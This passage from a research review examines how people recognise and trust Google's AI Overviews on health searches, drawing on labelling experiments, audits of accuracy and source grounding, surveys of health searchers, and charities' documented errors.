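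The result seems to contradict Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, but half of the Montréal tasks involved shopping. In the field experiment, summaries had no measurable effect when people were ready to buy something, so the shopping tasks would have made any overall effect in Montréal harder to detect. People may also click more in a laboratory, where someone has asked them to complete a search, than they would at home, so the field experiment is better evidence about everyday clicking.

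The second study used an academic search engine for the social sciences. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 30 researchers and students to spend up to ten minutes on each of two searches, one with an AI summary of the top five results and one without. Participants rated the system's usefulness and their own workload, satisfaction and confidence in choosing what to read.

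All four ratings were slightly better with the summary, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For example, average satisfaction was 5.37 out of 7 with a summary and 4.90 without, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than a point. People opened 18% fewer results per search with a summary (3.83 versus 4.67), but a study of 30 people is too small to show whether a difference of that size is real.

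Academic searchers are also looking for documents, which a summary can't replace. Participants had to save useful results to a list, which gave them a reason to keep looking through the results. They expanded the summary only about once per search on average, and one said, "I didn't notice it." Some of those who preferred the ordinary page thought the summary saved them no work because they would have to check it anyway. When the researchers checked ten summaries from the same model, they found only five fully correct.

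Neither study measured whether people's beliefs about a topic changed, so neither contradicts the experiment on raw milk and fluoride. A summary could change someone's mind without affecting their clicks or satisfaction.

### Labelling identical text

If people often fail to recognise AI text, one remedy is to label it. The European Union and China have already adopted labelling rules. Two experiments from the summer of 2024 tested how people respond when they know that AI wrote something.

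*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,861 British adults. Participants saw an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, on a page that looked like the BBC News website. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The sample came from randomly selected addresses, so it represents the public better than the paid volunteers in most of these experiments.

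The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

The researchers had first told half of the sample what generative AI is and that news organisations were starting to use it. This made people less suspicious of the labelled article, contrary to what the researchers expected. The results imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.24 points among people who weren't given this information and by only 0.08 among those who were. If unfamiliarity causes much of the distrust, a label may have less effect now that far more people use AI.

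The experiment can't show whether the label made the article less persuasive, because it didn't measure people's support for the policy before they read the article. The article may not have changed anyone's mind even without the label.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured 1,601 Americans' support for a policy before and after they read a message in favour of it. GPT-4o wrote the messages, which covered four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or importing drugs. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about the author.

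The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed this effect by an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label. The margin of error allows for a loss of up to 1.7 points, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the persuasive effect, and perhaps none of it. The label also didn't clearly change how accurate people thought the message was. Messages attributed to an AI expert persuaded older participants about three points less than messages attributed to a human expert, but the researchers found no such difference for the other four characteristics they examined.

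The two experiments produced different results on perceived accuracy. The wording of the labels may be one reason, because "expert" AI sounds more reliable than ChatGPT alone. The messages also cited a lot of evidence and experts, and people may judge that kind of argument on its merits. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had strong opinions. Someone searching for information about a new diagnosis may also lack strong opinions, but neither experiment tested health summaries or a results page.

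Similarly, the summaries that changed attitudes in the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues all had the heading "AI Overview", so a label doesn't cancel a summary's influence. The experiment didn't include summaries without the heading, so it can't show whether the heading weakened that influence.

### Links, highlighting and explanations

The largest experiment on these questions compared the AI label with several other signals. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral took answers to nine questions from an early version of AI Overviews and showed them to participants. One group saw the answers presented as AI results, while another saw the same text formatted as a featured snippet and was told that AI had not written it.

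People trusted the text slightly less when they believed it came from AI. This result is fragile, because it was the only main finding that weakened when Li and Aral tested for chance with a different method. On the question of how often adults need vaccines, people were less willing to share the AI version, but they didn't trust it significantly less.

Another group saw the AI answers with links to sources, and trusted them more than people who saw the answers without links. Trust rose by about the same amount whether or not the links were sound. For some answers, Li and Aral had replaced a working link with one that was broken, irrelevant or invented. They didn't need to do this for the questions on inflation and vaccines, because Google's original answers already contained faulty links.

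The result is narrower than the paper's conclusion suggests. The researchers usually replaced only one link in an answer, and the others still worked. A person would notice the problem only by opening the replaced link or by knowing the subject well enough to see that the source didn't fit. The experiment doesn't show that people would trust an answer in which every source was fake. Links also didn't significantly raise trust on the questions about vaccines or universal healthcare, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to health.

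Still, the links raised trust most among people with less education and people who had never worked in technology. These groups may take a list of sources as a sign that someone has checked the answer. However, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that in 2025 Google gave references with 92% of its AI answers overall but only half of those about Covid.

Another group in the 2024 experiment saw coloured highlighting. Green meant Google had found similar information elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting information or none. Highlighting reduced trust, and orange alone reduced it more than orange and green together. Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI less when they are shown its confidence, whether high or low. But nobody saw only green, so the whole reduction could have been a sensible response to the orange warnings.

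A general explanation of how AI search works, including its weaknesses, had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The explanation came from Google's description and gave more space to the safeguards than to the mistakes, so an independent explanation might have a different effect.

### What a label can do

A clear label tells people who wrote a text. When Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed readers a message without naming its author, 31% thought AI had written it, 39% thought a person had, and the rest weren't sure. When the researchers said that AI was the author, 94.6% believed them.

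Those readers received a direct statement about a single piece of text. A small heading on a busy page has less effect, and about a fifth of people missed it on the mock results pages. The wording of labels also varies. Amazon's summaries begin with "Customers say", which fairly describes the source but could make readers think that customers wrote the text. A search engine would create the same problem if it put "According to the NHS" above a paragraph written by a language model.

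Knowing whether AI wrote a text is useful even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion. Readers can then choose to avoid AI text, or open the source when the exact wording matters, as it does with a drug dose.

These experiments don't show that a label makes people check what they read. In the British experiment, a label made participants slightly less interested in finding out more. If health searchers reacted the same way, some would dismiss a summary without looking for anything better. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt warn that a label may also make unlabelled text seem more reliable than it is. This would matter on a results page where AI writes text in several places but only one has a prominent heading.

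One sign that a label might encourage care is that people in Li and Aral's experiment spent longer on the text when they believed it was from AI than when they saw it as a featured snippet. They may have been weighing it up more carefully, or the less familiar layout may have slowed them down. Adding links also led to more clicks and more time. But the researchers recorded clicks even from people whose answers had no links, so the totals don't measure how often people opened a source.

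A signal attached to a particular claim may help readers more than a label on the whole summary. Aral and colleagues cite research in which highlighting uncertain claims made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, without slowing them down. They also want every important claim to link directly to the passage that supports it. Someone checking a maximum dose could then read one sentence instead of eleven web pages. Any such signal, including the health warnings Google adds to some summaries, can help only the people who see it.

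### How closely mock pages resemble real searching

With a mock page, researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same, so they can show that a summary caused a change in attitude. But people don't use a mock page as they would use Google. In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, participants hadn't chosen the topic and couldn't open any of the results, so they couldn't check a claim even if they wanted to.

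Parts of the design probably made the summaries seem more influential than they are. The researchers deliberately made them one-sided, whereas a real summary might mention both benefits and harms. They also questioned people immediately, so it is unclear whether the change lasted until the next day. The Amazon experiment has a similar problem, because its rewritten summaries were more extreme than those shoppers usually see.

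Other features of the design could have made the effect look smaller than it is. The mock results came from invented sites such as factcenter.com, and a summary that cites a well-known hospital might be more convincing. Participants also had plenty of time to read the opposing results below the summary, whereas many people on Google read the summary and leave. Real searchers may also see similar summaries on the same topic many times.

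For *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten real Google results pages and tracked where 36 people in Melbourne looked. People still scanned the ordinary links in the familiar way, but they paid significantly more attention to the AI text above them. The researchers filled in the queries beforehand, removed the links from the AI Overviews because these didn't work with the eye-tracking equipment, and left out health topics to avoid causing discomfort. The study is good evidence about where people look on a page, but it can't show how they use a summary's sources when they are worried about a symptom.

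A browser extension could combine the two kinds of experiment. It could leave AI Overviews visible and randomly give some people a larger heading, or a notice that AI wrote the text and may have misread its sources. The researchers could record whether people opened those sources and then ask what they had learned from their own health searches. This would show whether a better label leaves people better informed when they use real pages to answer questions they care about.

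## Audits of AI summaries on health questions

How much it matters whether people recognise AI summaries depends partly on how good the summaries are. Mistaking one for a hospital's own advice would do little harm if it always matched what the hospital says. Researchers measure the quality of summaries with audits, in which they send a search engine a set of questions, save the pages it returns and score the summaries. No searchers take part, so an audit can't show who reads or believes the summaries.

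Accuracy and grounding need separate scores because a summary can give the right dose of a drug but link to a page that doesn't mention the dose, or faithfully repeat a page that is wrong. Some audits also score the quality of the cited sites, or check whether the summary advises people to see a doctor.

BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argues that the old list of search results from health agencies, hospitals, forums and blogs let patients compare sources, and that AI Overviews remove this step. The list is still below the summary, but someone who thinks they have read a hospital's advice has little reason to scroll and compare.

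### A parent's question about a bumped head

In the most recent and most thorough audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. They don't state which version of Gemini was writing the summaries at the time. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing chatbots. Doctors wrote a marking scheme, or rubric, for each conversation.

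Google returned an AI Overview for nearly all the questions, and the overviews averaged 283 words. Agnoli and colleagues also saved the first five ranked results, excluding videos. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those pages, although overviews with citations cited 8.5 pages on average.

The researchers checked grounding with HallOumi, a language model that classifies whether a source supports a statement. They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and compared it only with the pages Google had attached to it. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after her child bumped their head, the AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake. Neither HallOumi nor the human checkers found that instruction on any of the cited pages, so the researchers counted the statement as unsupported.

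The advice may still have been correct, but a parent who thought one of the linked sites had written the summary would believe that site had told her to keep her child awake, when its page didn't include that advice.

HallOumi judged 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check to be supported. It was stricter than people, so the researchers corrected the figure using 100 statements that they had also checked by hand. HallOumi had accepted 76.1% of the statements that people judged supported, and wrongly accepted 9.1% of those that people judged unsupported. If the true share of supported statements is 56.7%, a checker with those error rates would accept:

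0.761 × 56.7% + 0.091 × 43.3% = 47.1%

This matches HallOumi's result, so 56.7% is the best estimate. However, because the hand check covered only 100 statements, the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. Another 20.8% of the summaries' content was factual statements with no citation.

A paragraph passed if the cited pages backed at least half of its factual sentences, which was a generous threshold. But the scoring was also strict, because a statement failed if the page that supported it appeared elsewhere in the same AI Overview.

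Of the AI Overviews, 327 (9.4%) had no sources. The share was 17.6% for high-risk questions, 8.1% for medium-risk ones and 6.4% for low-risk ones. The researchers used their own definition of high risk, which covered possible emergencies and questions where an incomplete answer could leave out something crucial. Much of the gap comes from long questions, which were more likely to get an answer without sources. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the shares were 7.5% for high risk and 4.3% for low risk. The researchers didn't count videos as sources, so some of the 327 may have cited only videos.

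### What doctors wanted the answers to contain

A HealthBench rubric awards points for what a good answer should include and deducts points for what it should avoid. For example, an answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn.

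The AI Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored 54.2% on the criteria for accuracy and 21.6% on those for completeness, which cover the steps, caveats and warning signs a patient should know. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost and stated errors for 11%, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half of what they contained was false. Readers will find omissions especially hard to spot, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

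The stated errors are still worrying. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had listed at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews for those questions (about 460, or 13% of all those graded) contained one. One recommended checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. These figures exclude any mistakes the doctors hadn't listed.

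These errors were least common in answers about possible emergencies (13.0%) and most common where a question called for a detailed answer (35.4%). When someone needed urgent care, the AI Overview advised it with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 answers, but failed to do so in about 21.

There was almost no correlation (0.01) between the share of an answer's statements that were supported by its sources and its combined score for accuracy and completeness. AI Overviews without any sources scored 40.4%, compared with 39.2% for those with sources. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or that Google's system may find links after the text is written, but they couldn't test either explanation. Links are therefore a poor guide to whether a health summary is right, although Li and Aral found that they make people trust an answer more.

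### How far to trust the scores

Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, did the grading, because the rubrics contained 41,180 criteria. The researchers tested it on 3,000 chatbot answers that doctors had already graded. It agreed with the doctors slightly more closely than they agreed with one another, scoring 0.707 against 0.681 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But that test used only criteria that apply to many questions. The 22.2% depends on criteria written for individual questions, and nobody in this audit compared GPT-4.1's grading on those criteria with doctors' grading.

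Doctors can grade answers themselves only on a much smaller scale. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Dysphonia Patient Education*, two throat specialists graded answers from ChatGPT, AI Overviews and a website to 16 questions about voice disorders. The researchers collected the answers in August 2024 and removed the formatting so that their appearance wouldn't reveal their source.

The HealthBench questions are also much longer than ordinary searches, averaging 44 words, with one reaching 899. In 1,445 cases the researchers joined several messages from a conversation into a single query, which hardly anyone would type into Google. They therefore repeated the analysis on 1,714 single questions of up to 44 words. The score for accuracy and completeness barely changed, from 39.3% to 39.6%, and the share of statements that HallOumi accepted rose from 47.1% to 49.9%. So the longest questions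 don't explain the poor results, although even 44 words is long for a search.

The rubrics may have been too demanding for a summary. Doctors wrote them for chatbot replies, which tend to be longer than AI Overviews, and longer AI Overviews scored slightly better. Agnoli and colleagues also didn't score the ranked results against the same rubrics. Someone who opened two of the top five pages might have found more of what the doctors wanted, or less, so the 38.2% doesn't show whether people would be better informed without the summary.

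### Baby care and pregnancy

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used shorter questions and had people do most of the scoring. They entered 1,508 questions about babies and pregnancy, based on real Bing searches, into Google on 8 and 9 April 2025, well before Google moved its summaries to Gemini 3.

Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet on 322 of the results pages, and the two were inconsistent in 32.3% of these cases. When the researchers compared only the words Google had highlighted, which may be all a hurried reader takes in, the inconsistency rate was 40.7%.

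One question was whether feta is unsafe during pregnancy. The AI Overview warned that it can be, but the featured snippet listed feta among safe dairy foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. For lunch meat, the snippet described deli meat as unsafe, while the AI Overview described lunch meat as generally safe but recommended heating it.

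Direct contradictions like these were rare, appearing on 1.8% of the pages (about six). More often the two boxes gave different numbers (18.7%) or differed in their conditions, emphasis or relevance (11.8%). Some of these differences are slight. For example, babies can start cereal at around 6 months according to one answer, and can eat it by 7 or 8 months according to the other. Hu and colleagues didn't judge which answer was right, so the 32.3% is not an error rate.

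When an AI summary and a snippet disagree, a reader who recognises both formats can open the page the snippet came from and check whether its advice about feta applies only to pasteurised cheese. A reader who thinks Google wrote both, or that health websites did, has no obvious reason to check one before the other.

Only 11% of the AI Overviews and 7% of the featured snippets advised people to consult a medical professional, even as an option. Google maintains that its summaries "inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice" (quoted in Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). The 11% figure doesn't disprove this, because Hu and colleagues had no standard for which questions need such advice. A parent who asks how long baby acne lasts may not need to see a doctor. The much higher rate of referrals in the September 2026 audit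 came from questions that described possible emergencies.

The wording of a question had no clear effect on the slant of the answer. The researchers compared neutral, positive and negative versions of 118 questions, such as whether it is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants to have juice. If the answers had echoed the wording, anxious parents would have received more alarming advice than confident ones.

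The researchers also found 157 AI Overviews in the code of results pages where Google had hidden them from users. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and only 31% were consistent with the featured snippet, compared with 67%. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google was evidently holding back some of its worst summaries. It has also become more willing to show AI answers on at least one sensitive topic. Aral and colleagues found them on only 1% of Covid searches in 2024 but on over 66% in 2025.

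### Why estimates of grounding differ

Other audits have found that the cited pages support the summaries much more often. Xu and colleagues split the summaries for trending searches into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. Health did best of their 19 topics, with 94.8% of claims supported. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, tested AI Overviews for *The New York Times* and got a result between the two.

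| Audit | Searches and Gemini version | Questions | What the text had to match | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Early 2026, Gemini 3 | Difficult factual questions | The passages Google linked to | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026, probably Gemini 3 | Trending searches | Any page the summary cited | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026, version not stated | Health questions | A page attached to that statement | 57% of statements |

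The different tests probably explain part of the spread. Suppose a summary gives the correct maximum dose of a painkiller, but the link beside it leads to a page about side effects. Another page in the list gives the dose. Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. The second test is closer to how a reader checks a sentence by clicking the link beside it.

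The results also depend on the questions asked. Trending searches are simpler than HealthBench conversations, and in the September audit, support was somewhat lower for questions with longer rubrics. The 94.8% figure for health comes from only 74 AI Overviews.

The 11.0% might be too high, because Xu and colleagues couldn't check videos or social media posts. If those sources backed every unsupported claim in the summaries that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5%. Most of the unsupported claims didn't appear on any of the pages the researchers could read. For 2.7% of all claims, however, a cited page directly contradicted the summary.

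### Newer models

In Oumi's test, the share of Google's AI Overviews with the correct answer rose from 85% in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, to 91% in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the test covered 4,326 searches. It used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers.

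But the sources had become less useful for checking the answers. On the 158 questions where Webb could compare the two versions directly, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were correct with every claim supported fell from 52% to 38%. The share that were correct but included at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder reports 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158.

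Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. SimpleQA's questions are also unusually hard, because OpenAI selected ones that at least one AI model had got wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version made by Google are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. Oumi sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it benefits from publicity about unsupported claims. Oumi also compared claims only with the passages Google's links pointed to, but Gemini may have used other parts of the same pages.

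If health summaries changed in the same way, they are now right more often but harder to verify. Nobody appears to have tested this by asking both versions the same health questions. Comparing the baby care results from April 2025 with the HealthBench results from September 2026 wouldn't test it, because the two audits differ in the model and in almost everything else.

### Whether the cited sites are better or worse

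Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite better sites than the ranked results. Aral and colleagues found that AI search showed significantly more low-credibility sources than traditional search in 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues, using credibility scores from 0 to 1, found the opposite in spring 2026 when they compared cited sites with the whole first page. Their result depended on how many of the ranked results they included.

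| Ranked results included | Average score of cited sites | Average score of ranked results |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The top few search results come from slightly more credible sites than the AI Overview's sources, but lower-ranked results bring down the page's average credibility. Half of all first-page links led to social media, forums or video platforms, compared with 14.2% of the links cited in AI Overviews. For health searches, the figures were 26.7% and 10.7%.

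The health audits fit this pattern. Hu and colleagues compared the sites cited in AI Overviews with the full page of ranked results. Among the most common sites, shops and social media made up 17% of the cited sources but 35% of the ranked results. Agnoli and colleagues used only the first five results and found the cited pages slightly worse on four of six quality criteria. For example, 59% of the cited pages had an identifiable medical expert or a recognised institution behind them, compared with 64% of the ranked ones.

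The earlier finding by Aral and colleagues is harder to reconcile. They sorted sites into broad categories instead of giving each a score, and Google's choice of sources may have changed since. The top few search results are the most relevant comparison, because people seldom look much further down. AI Overviews cite slightly worse sites than those results.

Comparing percentages also overstates how much the mix of health sites changes. In the September audit, the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, appeared 1,158 times in the ranked results and 1,119 times in the AI Overviews' citations. Its share fell from 8.0% to 4.7% because the AI Overviews cited many more pages from other sites, including commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline. The UK's National Health Service appeared less often in the citations, 364 times compared with 442 in the ranked results.

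None of these measures shows whether a particular page is accurate. Xu and colleagues used scores that come from ratings of news sites and cover only about 60% of the cited links. Some of Agnoli and colleagues' criteria reward a page for showing its author, date and funding, which a misleading health blog can also do.

### Videos and the search engine's own pages

The September audit left out videos, one of the main sources of health summaries. Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026) examined 900 American health searches in *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google’s AI overviews* and found that YouTube was the second most cited site, whereas the ranked results favoured clinical authorities. YouTube came first, with 4.43% of all citations, in a German study of 50,807 health searches from December 2025, which Deda (2026) reports for the marketing-software firm SE Ranking in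 *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*.

A link to YouTube could lead to a hospital's channel or to someone selling supplements. Of the 25 videos the German summaries cited most often, 24 came from medical channels such as hospitals and clinics. But those 25 make up less than 1% of the YouTube links, and nobody checked the rest. Google responded that AI Overviews are meant to show high-quality content from reputable sources in any format, according to eWEEK's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*.

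Deda also classes only 34% of the citations as coming from more reliable kinds of organisation. Its definition of "more reliable" excludes public broadcasters, including Germany's NDR, the second most cited site, so the remaining 66% is less alarming than it sounds. Deda didn't classify the ranked results in the same way, so the figure can't show whether the AI Overviews' sources were worse.

Baidu, a Chinese search engine, relies heavily on its own services for its AI summaries. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) put 500 questions to Baidu and Google in June and July 2026. Baidu showed a summary for 82% of the questions in Chinese and for 97.7% of those about health, though only a few dozen were about health. The sites it cited most included its own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service. A single site accounted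 for 27.1% of Baidu's citations, compared with 5.5% for the most cited site on Google in English.

Li and colleagues compared Google's answers to the same health questions in English and Chinese, but didn't grade them. The answers were broadly similar in meaning, yet only 3.4% of the sites Google cited appeared in both languages.

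## Surveys of health searchers and documented errors

Audits don't involve searchers, so they can't show how many people read AI answers about their health or what they do next. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed a representative sample of 1,653 US adults on both questions in the second half of April 2025. Of these, 79% said they were likely to go online with a specific question about a symptom or condition. Search engines were the most common online source, used at least occasionally by 71%, compared with 48% for sites such as WebMD and 35% for federal health agencies.

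The Annenberg Public Policy Center then asked whether people had seen an AI-generated response at the top of the results when they searched for health information. Its *ASAPH W24 AI and PCP Items* (2025), which gives the full wording and answers, shows that 57% of all adults said yes, 16% said no and 15% weren't sure. The other 12% said they don't look for health information online, and excluding them gives the published figure of 65% who said yes. Among people who search, 75% of those aged 35 to 49 said they had seen an AI response, compared with 49% of those aged 65 and over.

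The question mentioned AI and named Google's AI Overview and Bing's Copilot as examples, so it has the same weakness as the general surveys.

### What people make of the answers

Annenberg asked only the 1,032 people who remembered seeing AI answers how reliable they had found the health information. Of these, 55% had found it somewhat reliable, 8% very reliable and 25% unreliable. The group makes up 57% of adults, so the 63% who gave a favourable answer are about 36% of all adults, although Annenberg writes that "most Americans" consider such information reliable.

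| When searching for health information | Always or often | Sometimes | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI response gives the answer I need | 31% | 45% | 18% |
| After reading it, I go on to click links | 65% | 24% | 8% |

Respondents in the second row reported more clicking than the records show. Of the respondents, 31% said they always click and 34% said they often do. If "often" means at least half the time, the average across all respondents is at least 48%. In Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, only 28% of searches with a summary led to an outside website. The gap is large enough to suggest that many people overestimate their clicking here too, although they may well click more when they are worried about their health.

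Doctors have limited opportunities to correct what people read. Among people who look for health information online and see a doctor or other provider regularly, 12% always or often mention what they found, while 46% rarely or never do. About a third said appointments usually don't leave enough time to discuss it.

### People who search but don't "use AI"

More recent surveys mostly cover chatbots. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. In the previous year, 68% had used a search engine for health information or advice and 32% had used an AI tool or chatbot. Even if everyone who used AI had also used a search engine, that leaves 36% of adults who had searched for health information without, by their own account, using AI. KFF notes that many people may get AI-generated health information from search engines without looking for it.

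Some of these people would probably object if they knew the summaries were AI-generated. Among adults who hadn't used AI for physical health advice, 18% trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 69% of those who had.

The chatbot surveys also show what people want from AI when they are ill. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 25% said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. Yet in an earlier Pew survey that Healthcare Dive describes, only 18% rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate. People may call an answer helpful because it is quick and easy to understand.

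In a May poll of 2,480 adults, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Among all adults, 56% were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false, as were 69% of monthly users, but neither poll tested whether they could.

### The Guardian's examples

In January 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, published an investigation into AI Overviews on medical searches. According to Search Engine Journal, the newspaper ran a range of health searches and showed the results to charities, medical experts and patient information groups.

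Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the AI Overview for one of the searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", gave a mass of numbers with little context and made no allowance for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. In The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, objects that a liver function test is a collection of different blood tests, and that the list in bold made it easy to miss that the numbers might not apply to the reader's own test. She also objects that the summary left out that people with serious liver disease can get normal results, an omission that would be dangerous even if every number were right.

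The British Liver Trust (2026) adds that many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage. Its chief executive, Pamela Healy, fears that some will compare their results with Google's figures, decide they are healthy and miss a follow-up appointment. Many people turn to AI when they receive test results before they can discuss them with a doctor or other provider. In KFF's March poll, 28% of people who had used AI for health said this was a major reason.

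Another AI Overview suggested that people with pancreatic cancer avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect". In Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), she explains that patients who followed the advice might get too few calories, struggle to put on weight and become too weak for chemotherapy or potentially life-saving surgery.

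Pancreatic Cancer UK's *Diet and pancreatic cancer* states that patients don't need a special diet and that there are no foods to avoid. The cancer can leave people short of the enzymes that digest food, but they can take replacement enzymes, a treatment called PERT. Someone who had just been diagnosed would be unlikely to know this, and could easily believe advice to cut out fatty food because it might seem a sensible way to ease their symptoms.

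The third error came up in a search for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests". The Eve Appeal, a charity for gynaecological cancers, found that the AI Overview listed the Pap test as a way to check for this cancer. In fact, the Pap test is an older form of cervical screening, which looks for cell changes in the cervix before they become cancer. A woman with symptoms of vaginal cancer might therefore assume that a recent clear result ruled the disease out and put off seeing a doctor.

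The Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* notes that Britain used the Pap test until 2019 and that the United States still does. The forum is a UK membership body for people who produce health information. The Eve Appeal complains that AI Overviews include irrelevant material from other countries. That may have happened here, but the charity doesn't trace the claim to a particular page. When it repeated the search, it got different text from different sources.

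Mind, a mental health charity, also objected to summaries about psychosis and eating disorders. Its head of information, Stephen Buckley, said some contained "very dangerous advice" or could lead people to avoid seeking help. Search Engine Journal's account doesn't include the wording of those summaries, so they are harder to assess than the other three.

### How much weight the examples can bear

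The critics had a stake in the issue. The Patient Information Forum (2026), which runs a quality mark for health information, worked with the Guardian on the series. Many of its members are charities that have lost visitors since AI Overviews arrived. Most of the people quoted are charity executives, not clinicians. Still, their objections are specific enough for any doctor to check.

The examples can't show how often AI Overviews are wrong, because newspapers and charities look for errors and publish the worst ones. A survey of the forum's members can't show this either. In it, 49% had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their own subject in AI Overviews, but a charity that found one mistake in a hundred searches would count towards that figure. Audits measure frequency better, and the September 2026 audit suggests that omissions like the one about liver disease are much more common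 than false statements.

### Google's reply

Google told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". It said that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It also said that the vast majority of AI Overviews are factual and helpful, and that their accuracy is "on a par" with other search features, including featured snippets.

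The point about reputable sources is weak, because the audits found many statements that the linked pages didn't support. Search Engine Journal gives no figures from Google to support the comparison with featured snippets. Even if AI summaries and snippets are equally accurate, an error in a snippet is easier to trace, because Google copied it from one page.

Google later told Gizmodo and The Independent that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. That leaves open the possibility that some examples were inaccurate, and Google didn't say which. The response also doesn't address the main complaint about the liver summary, since correct numbers can still mislead someone who doesn't know that a normal result can't rule out disease. Google did say that it makes broad improvements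 when summaries miss context.

### What Google removed

Later in January, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the AI Overviews for two searches about the normal range for "liver blood tests" and for "liver function tests". Gizmodo tried both two days later and saw short excerpts from websites instead. But The Independent reported that close variants such as "lft reference range" still produced a summary, and that Google was reviewing those too.

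At the end of the month, the British Liver Trust welcomed the change but warned that people who phrased the question differently might still get a misleading answer. Removing summaries for individual searches protects only people who type those same words. Patients may well use other wordings, such as the abbreviation "LFT" copied from a lab report.

The charity says it first noticed the problem in early 2025. Patient Information Forum's *Google AI search results and the health sector* describes a meeting of 70 health organisations that March, which led to a report on the risks. The forum presented the report to Google in July, six months before the removals. Google may not have known about the liver summaries until the Guardian contacted it, but the timing suggests that press coverage achieved more than the charities' approach to Google.

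### Where the warnings appear

Annenberg reported in 2025 that AI Overviews on health ended with a small-print disclaimer. It told readers to consult a professional for medical advice or diagnosis and warned that AI responses may include mistakes. In a follow-up to the Guardian's investigation, Gregory reports that Google played down these warnings and showed no disclaimer when it first presented people with medical advice. A disclaimer at the end of a long summary stays hidden until the reader expands the text.

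This affects recognition as well as safety. The disclaimer is one of the few labels, apart from the heading, that identify the answer as AI-generated. A person who overlooks the heading and reads only the opening lines will also miss the disclaimer.

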